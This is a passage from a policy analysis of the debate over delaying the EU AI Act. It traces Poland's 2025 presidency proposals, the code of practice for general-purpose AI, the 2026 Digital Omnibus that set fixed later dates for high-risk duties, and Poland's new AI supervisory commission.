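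A separate, shorter bill could have moved faster. The sustainability delay took about seven weeks from the Commission's proposal to final adoption in April 2025. To repeat this before 2 August, the Commission would have had to propose a bill by mid-June and get it through Parliament and the Council without difficulty, and it had no such bill ready. There was more time to delay the high-risk rules, because the main group was not due until August 2026, more than eight months after the November proposal. Even so, the postponement took effect only on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

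For the general-purpose rules, Standerski suggested that, in the meantime, the Commission informally agree not to take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the law on time. This was possible because the Commission has wide discretion over which countries it sues. The arrangement could have protected a government that was late in naming its supervisory authorities. But it would have solved only part of the problem he had raised, because the duties for general-purpose models fall on companies and would still have applied to them.

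Enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules was to begin a year after the duties took effect, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, according to Profit's *EU delays AI code of practice rollout to end of 2025* (2025). Providers therefore did not face immediate fines, even if the code was unfinished on 2 August.

### The argument over stopping the clock

Supporters of a delay argued mainly that it was unfair to hold companies to rules before anyone had fully explained them. CCIA Europe told the Commission that providers needed "a reasonable compliance window" once the code and guidelines existed, Andrews reported. Helzer and Torres criticized the Act more generally, arguing that its language was too broad, its duties were unclear and it was already burdening small businesses. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that a company could not ask a regulator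 to confirm that its way of complying was good enough, and would find out only if a regulator challenged it or somebody took the company to court.

Forty-six chief executives of European companies asked on 3 July for a two-year pause covering high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Caroli and Uuk's *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready* (2025).

Opponents of a delay replied on 9 July in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The letter was signed by 43 organisations and nine individual experts. The organisations included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Polish Panoptykon Foundation. The signatories cited the Polish note and the meetings at which governments had discussed it. Their most pointed argument was that industry was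 mainly responsible for the delay in writing the missing standards and was now using that delay as a reason to postpone the law.

The charge is serious for large companies with experts on the standards committees, but weaker against a small firm that has no seat there and has to comply. Standerski had accepted part of the argument when he warned that a postponement could slow the work further, although he drew a different conclusion.

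The signatories also feared that a bill to change the dates would also change other parts of the Act. They pointed to the first simplification package, which they said had "significantly diluted" the EU's sustainability laws. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and asked for a full impact assessment and public consultation before any change. The Commission had not yet set up the advisory forum through which the Act gives civil society a formal voice.

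Keeping the bill short was one way to address fears that a delay would reopen more of the Act. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) pointed to a recent precedent, a simple law that did little more than postpone deadlines. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, also expected a change of dates to pass faster than a substantial revision. But he opposed giving way under pressure, even though Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition.

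Eduardo Ustaran, a data protection lawyer, thought a pause would be less dramatic than that. He recalled the two *Schrems* judgments, in which the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Regulators had then given companies time to adjust rather than pursuing them the next day. Ustaran still advised companies to keep preparing, because regulators would expect to see progress.

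The case for delay was strongest for high-risk systems, where the standards were missing and there was still time to change the law. It was much weaker for general-purpose models, because the code was a few weeks from completion and enforcement was a year away. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that the code was late partly because of mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The pressure to postpone the rules had therefore helped delay the code, and that delay was one of the reasons for postponing them.

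### From Gdańsk to the AI Board

Standerski expected the debate to continue at three meetings before the end of the month. The first was the presidency's digital summit in Gdańsk on 17 and 18 June. The summit was a conference rather than a Council meeting, so it could not make decisions. The presidency reported on it to the telecommunications working party the following week as an item for information.

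The working party took up the delay at its meeting on 24 June. Beforehand, national delegates received questions asking how they would simplify the EU's digital laws, which gave governments that had stayed silent in Luxembourg a second chance to respond. The Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025) lists the Polish note for an "exchange of views", whereas 18 days earlier ministers had only taken note of it. The agenda also included the handover to Denmark, so Poland opened the detailed discussion on the same day it handed the subject over.

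The AI Board met on 30 June, the last day of the presidency. In March its members had planned to discuss standardisation and the Commission's new plan for AI investment at this meeting, and Standerski expected the timing of the Act to come up as well. Three days later a Commission spokesperson said that the Board was discussing when to implement the code of practice, "with the end of 2025 being considered", according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025). This was a smaller step than the one Standerski had suggested, because delaying a voluntary code would not delay the legal duties, which were still due to begin on 2 August.

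## What became of the proposals, July 2025 to December 2026

The Commission published the final code of practice on 10 July 2025, ten days into Denmark's presidency, so the code was not delayed to the end of the year. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. The rules for general-purpose models started to apply the next day. Standerski had wanted those rules to wait for the code, but the code was ready before they applied.

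The code contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. It includes a standard form for documenting a model, and its appendices explain how to evaluate a model and how to identify and reduce large-scale risks. Companies saw the final text 23 days before they had to meet the duties it covers.

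The public consultation on the third draft had closed on 30 March, four days before the AI Office briefed governments. The approval in August gave governments a formal say, but only once the text was finished. Bertuzzi had warned in June that a request for changes from any member state could push the approval past 2 August, but no such request delayed it.

Once the code was in place, little remained of the argument for delaying the general-purpose rules. The debate narrowed to high-risk systems, which still had no standards.

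### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

Denmark confirmed in a note to the other governments dated 23 September that the standards were late, and asked whether this could justify a pause. Governments were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

The Danish minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said in October that companies had neither the guidelines nor the standards they needed, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, names Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters of a pause and describes the Commission as reluctant to reopen the issue. The article also cites a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, that the debate was a "vicious circle" in which governments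 that expected a pause might put off naming their supervisory authorities.

Poland is missing from that list of supporters, although Agence Europe had earlier named it among the countries where the idea was gaining ground. The list may be incomplete, but by then the Polish government was promoting a milder measure. In an informal paper for the telecommunications working party, probably from September, it proposed suspending fines under the high-risk rules for six to twelve months, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. National authorities could still have checked whether a hiring system, for example, met the Act's requirements, but they could not have issued fines. Poland also wanted regulators to recognise other ways of complying where no standard existed yet.

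This would have been better for job applicants than a postponement, because the duties would have started in August 2026 as planned. But it would have been worse for companies, because they would still have had to follow requirements that no standard explained, which was the problem Standerski had started from.

The Commission went further than Poland's paper when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The high-risk duties would start only after the Commission formally decided that standards or other adequate tools were available. They would apply six months after that decision to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and twelve months after it to systems in products such as medical devices. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

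If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 September 2027, three months before the final date. Standerski had asked for a similar arrangement in June, but without a final date.

The mechanism did not survive the negotiations. In December 2025, Denmark asked governments in a discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), whether they supported the mechanism, wanted the AI Board to have more say in judging the tools, or preferred dates that did not depend on the tools. Because the law had to pass before 2 August 2026, Denmark wanted a first exchange of views even though many national governments and parliaments had probably not finished studying the proposal.

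Cyprus took over the presidency in January and secured the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Negotiators from the Council and Parliament had hoped to finish in late April, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* they disagreed over products that EU safety law already covers. They agreed in May. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

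Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* notes that the final law turns the Commission's two end dates into fixed starting dates. This delays the rules by 16 months for hiring, credit and similar areas, and by 12 months for products. Companies now know when they have to comply, and those that help write the standards can no longer postpone the law by working slowly. But the law has the weakness Standerski pointed out in 2025. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will again have to choose between applying unclear rules and passing another delay.

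### The Polish list and the final text

The delay was one of many ideas that Poland had passed on to ministers in June 2025, and the others fared less well. The amendment eases requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports new regulatory sandboxes and stronger powers for the AI Office. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reproduces the amendment's full title, which names no laws other than the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery.

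| Idea in the Polish note | What happened in the amendment |
|---|---|
| Postpone high-risk duties if standards are missing | Changed: later dates, but fixed ones that do not depend on standards |
| Do the same for the Cyber Resilience Act | Left out |
| More exemptions or lighter duties for small firms | Partly taken up: easier requirements for certain categories of business |
| Sandboxes for testing before full compliance | Taken up and extended: a European sandbox will join the national ones |
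| Guidance on using personal data to reduce bias | Changed: a wider legal basis for some of this work |
| Make it easier to train AI on large sets of personal data | Left out: the GDPR itself stays as it was |
| Clarify which law prevails when two overlap | Taken up for machinery, not as a general rule |
| Align assessments with the Platform Work Directive | The directive stays as it was |
| Waivers or a fast track for simple high-risk systems sold in small numbers | No equivalent apparent |
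| A duty on all regulators to consider competitiveness and growth | No equivalent apparent |
| A forum of EU bodies to coordinate enforcement of digital laws | No equivalent apparent; the AI Office gains powers instead |

The table omits some ideas because they never needed an amendment. The Commission can publish templates and joint guidance under the existing Act, and governments can give small firms vouchers for conformity checks if they have the money. The ideas in the last three rows, which involve a waiver or a new duty on regulators, would have needed legislation. They would also have weakened the Act most.

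From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Nobody at Poland's industry roundtable seems to have requested this ban.

Standerski reached a similar verdict in an interview with Rzeczpospolita published on 18 May (*Wiceminister cyfryzacji*, 2026). He said that Poland was pleased with the agreement, but that it consisted mainly of delay and some added rules rather than simplification. He defended the delay as he had a year earlier, by arguing that standards were missing. He supported the new bans as necessary and good, but said that "these are not simplifications".

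Standerski was still unhappy about overlapping laws, which he called a systemic problem. Negotiators had agreed that some of the AI Act's rules would not apply to machinery, so that manufacturers would not have to do the same work twice. He argued that Polish law has clear rules for such conflicts, with specific provisions overriding general ones and later provisions overriding earlier ones. EU law does not work that way, so Polish companies and offices may not understand why the same conflicts are harder to resolve. Poland's note had asked for clarity on this point.

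### How much credit Poland can claim

The case for Polish influence is strongest for the European sandbox. In June 2025, five months before the Commission's proposal, Standerski called for sandboxes run jointly by regulators from several countries. He also told *Rzeczpospolita* that Poland had been asking for a European sandbox for many months. The sandbox in the amendment serves the same purpose, as it is meant to link national markets and let companies test on a larger scale. However, the evidence that Poland's request led to its inclusion is Standerski's own account.

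Poland has a weaker claim to credit for the delay, because the Commission was already considering one when the Polish note appeared, as Bertuzzi reported at the time. Poland's contribution was to put the idea before ministers, and Denmark and Cyprus then did the work in the Council. The Danish paper of December attributes the wish for speed to the Commission, member states and European companies, without singling out a country.

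Sedlák credits the delay largely to Czechia and leaves out Poland in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, an article on the Czech site Lupa.cz. In this account, Jan Kavalírek put the proposal to the Council on 6 June 2025 and gradually won over other countries. "Thanks to our initiative, all of Europe has gained extra time," he said.

Kavalírek did make the most far-reaching request at that meeting, and Czechia was still among the named supporters in October, when Poland was not. But Poland had circulated its note four days before he spoke. He also asked for a two-year delay, and no group of systems got that long. The article's account relies on Kavalírek, who has since left his government post to work as an "AI ambassador" for central and eastern Europe, so he has reasons to emphasize his role. Czechia, Poland, Denmark and the Commission all wanted some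 kind of delay, so it is hard to argue that any one of them was indispensable.

Outside assessments of the presidency's role are few, and most date from the summer of 2025, before anyone knew the outcome. Pinsent Masons made the reasonable but cautious forecast that the Polish proposals, which it called a precursor to the Commission's package, could influence either the package's contents or the Council's amendments. The Law Society of Ireland's *Keep it simple* contains the same assessment in almost the same words, so the two count as one opinion.

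Civil society groups were much harsher. Citizens Network Watchdog Poland saw the talks of 6 and 24 June as part of a deregulation trend that threatened democracy, and objected that the public had no access to information about the reasons for the changes or their likely effects. Critics also feared that a delay would lead to wider cuts. Negotiators did change other parts of the Act in the final law, but they also added two bans and strengthened the AI Office.

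Poland was in less of a hurry with the rest of the EU's simplification plans. The AI amendment was part of a larger Commission package that also covers data and cookies. On 9 June 2026, before a meeting of telecoms ministers, Standerski asked for "two to three months" of further talks on that package, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital 'omnibus' talks need longer, Polish official says, citing cookie rules*. He wanted more work on how websites ask for consent to cookies, and said Poland and other countries were developing alternatives. A year earlier, the presidency had ended its note by calling for faster simplification. This difference makes sense, since the AI amendment had an August deadline and mostly moved dates, while the dispute over cookie rules was about substance.

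### Applying the Act in Poland

While Poland was pressing the EU to give companies more time, it missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. The Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, passed the necessary law on 11 June 2026 (Rzeczpospolita, *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę*, 2026). President Karol Nawrocki signed it in July, and most of it took effect on 11 August, just over a year late.

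The law creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known by its Polish initials, KRiBSI. Its seven members are a chair, two deputies and one representative each from the consumer, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators. It consists mostly of people from outside the ministries, unlike the similarly named body Poland had planned before the presidency. It supervises the market for AI systems and acts as Poland's contact point for the EU.

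Standerski told *Rzeczpospolita* that in its daily contact with the market, the commission should put supporting development ahead of inspections. It will run a sandbox and issue individual opinions. The opinions would let a company check its reading of the Act with a regulator in advance. Critics had said during the debate on the delay that this option was missing.

Companies will compete for places in the sandbox, which will offer computing power and relief from some paperwork and will be free for small and medium-sized firms. The ministry dropped an earlier plan for a pilot that would have offered only some of these services for the first six months. In Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), Paula Skrzypecka, a technology lawyer, said she had never come across a project that really gained momentum from a sandbox and thought most businesses would learn more from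 their customers. She saw more use for sandboxes in developing systems for the public sector. Her doubts matter beyond the Polish law because Poland had promoted sandboxes in nearly every paper it wrote on the AI Act.

In Poland, the argument about openness extended to the choice of the first KRiBSI chair. In September 2026, 22 organisations asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). Watchdog Polska had also criticised the EU debate. The Senate held a public hearing five days after the appeal, with one candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska.

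Krzypkowska had run the digital ministry's research and innovation department, where she was responsible for PLLuM, a Polish language model, and for building two AI factories. Before that, she worked at Microsoft. At the hearing, civil society groups asked about the regulator's independence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). They had reason to ask, because although the law makes the commission independent, the ministry provides its administrative support, and its chair now supervises a market she had recently helped to build. The Sejm appointed her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions (Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026)), and the Senate agreed six days later.

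She plans to inspect systems that assess employees' emotions at work, which the Act already bans, and apps that "undress" people in photographs, which the amendment bans from December. She also wants to check whether deepfakes carry the required labels. In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview from 30 September, she said she wanted to concentrate on the risks of today's AI, such as a system that decides whether someone gets a job. Complaints were already arriving. But the delay that Poland supported moved the start of the high-risk requirements for hiring systems to December 2027, so her commission can do little to enforce them for the first year or so.

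The rules on inspections, proceedings and fines took effect on 28 October, and the commission had to hold its first meeting by 11 November, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Była szefowa "Wiadomości" z KRRiT trafi do nowej państwowej komisji ds. AI* (2026). The broadcasting regulator chose Marzena Paczuska as its representative on 19 October. In early December the commission had a chair and the legal power to fine companies, but it was not publicly clear whether its members had met.
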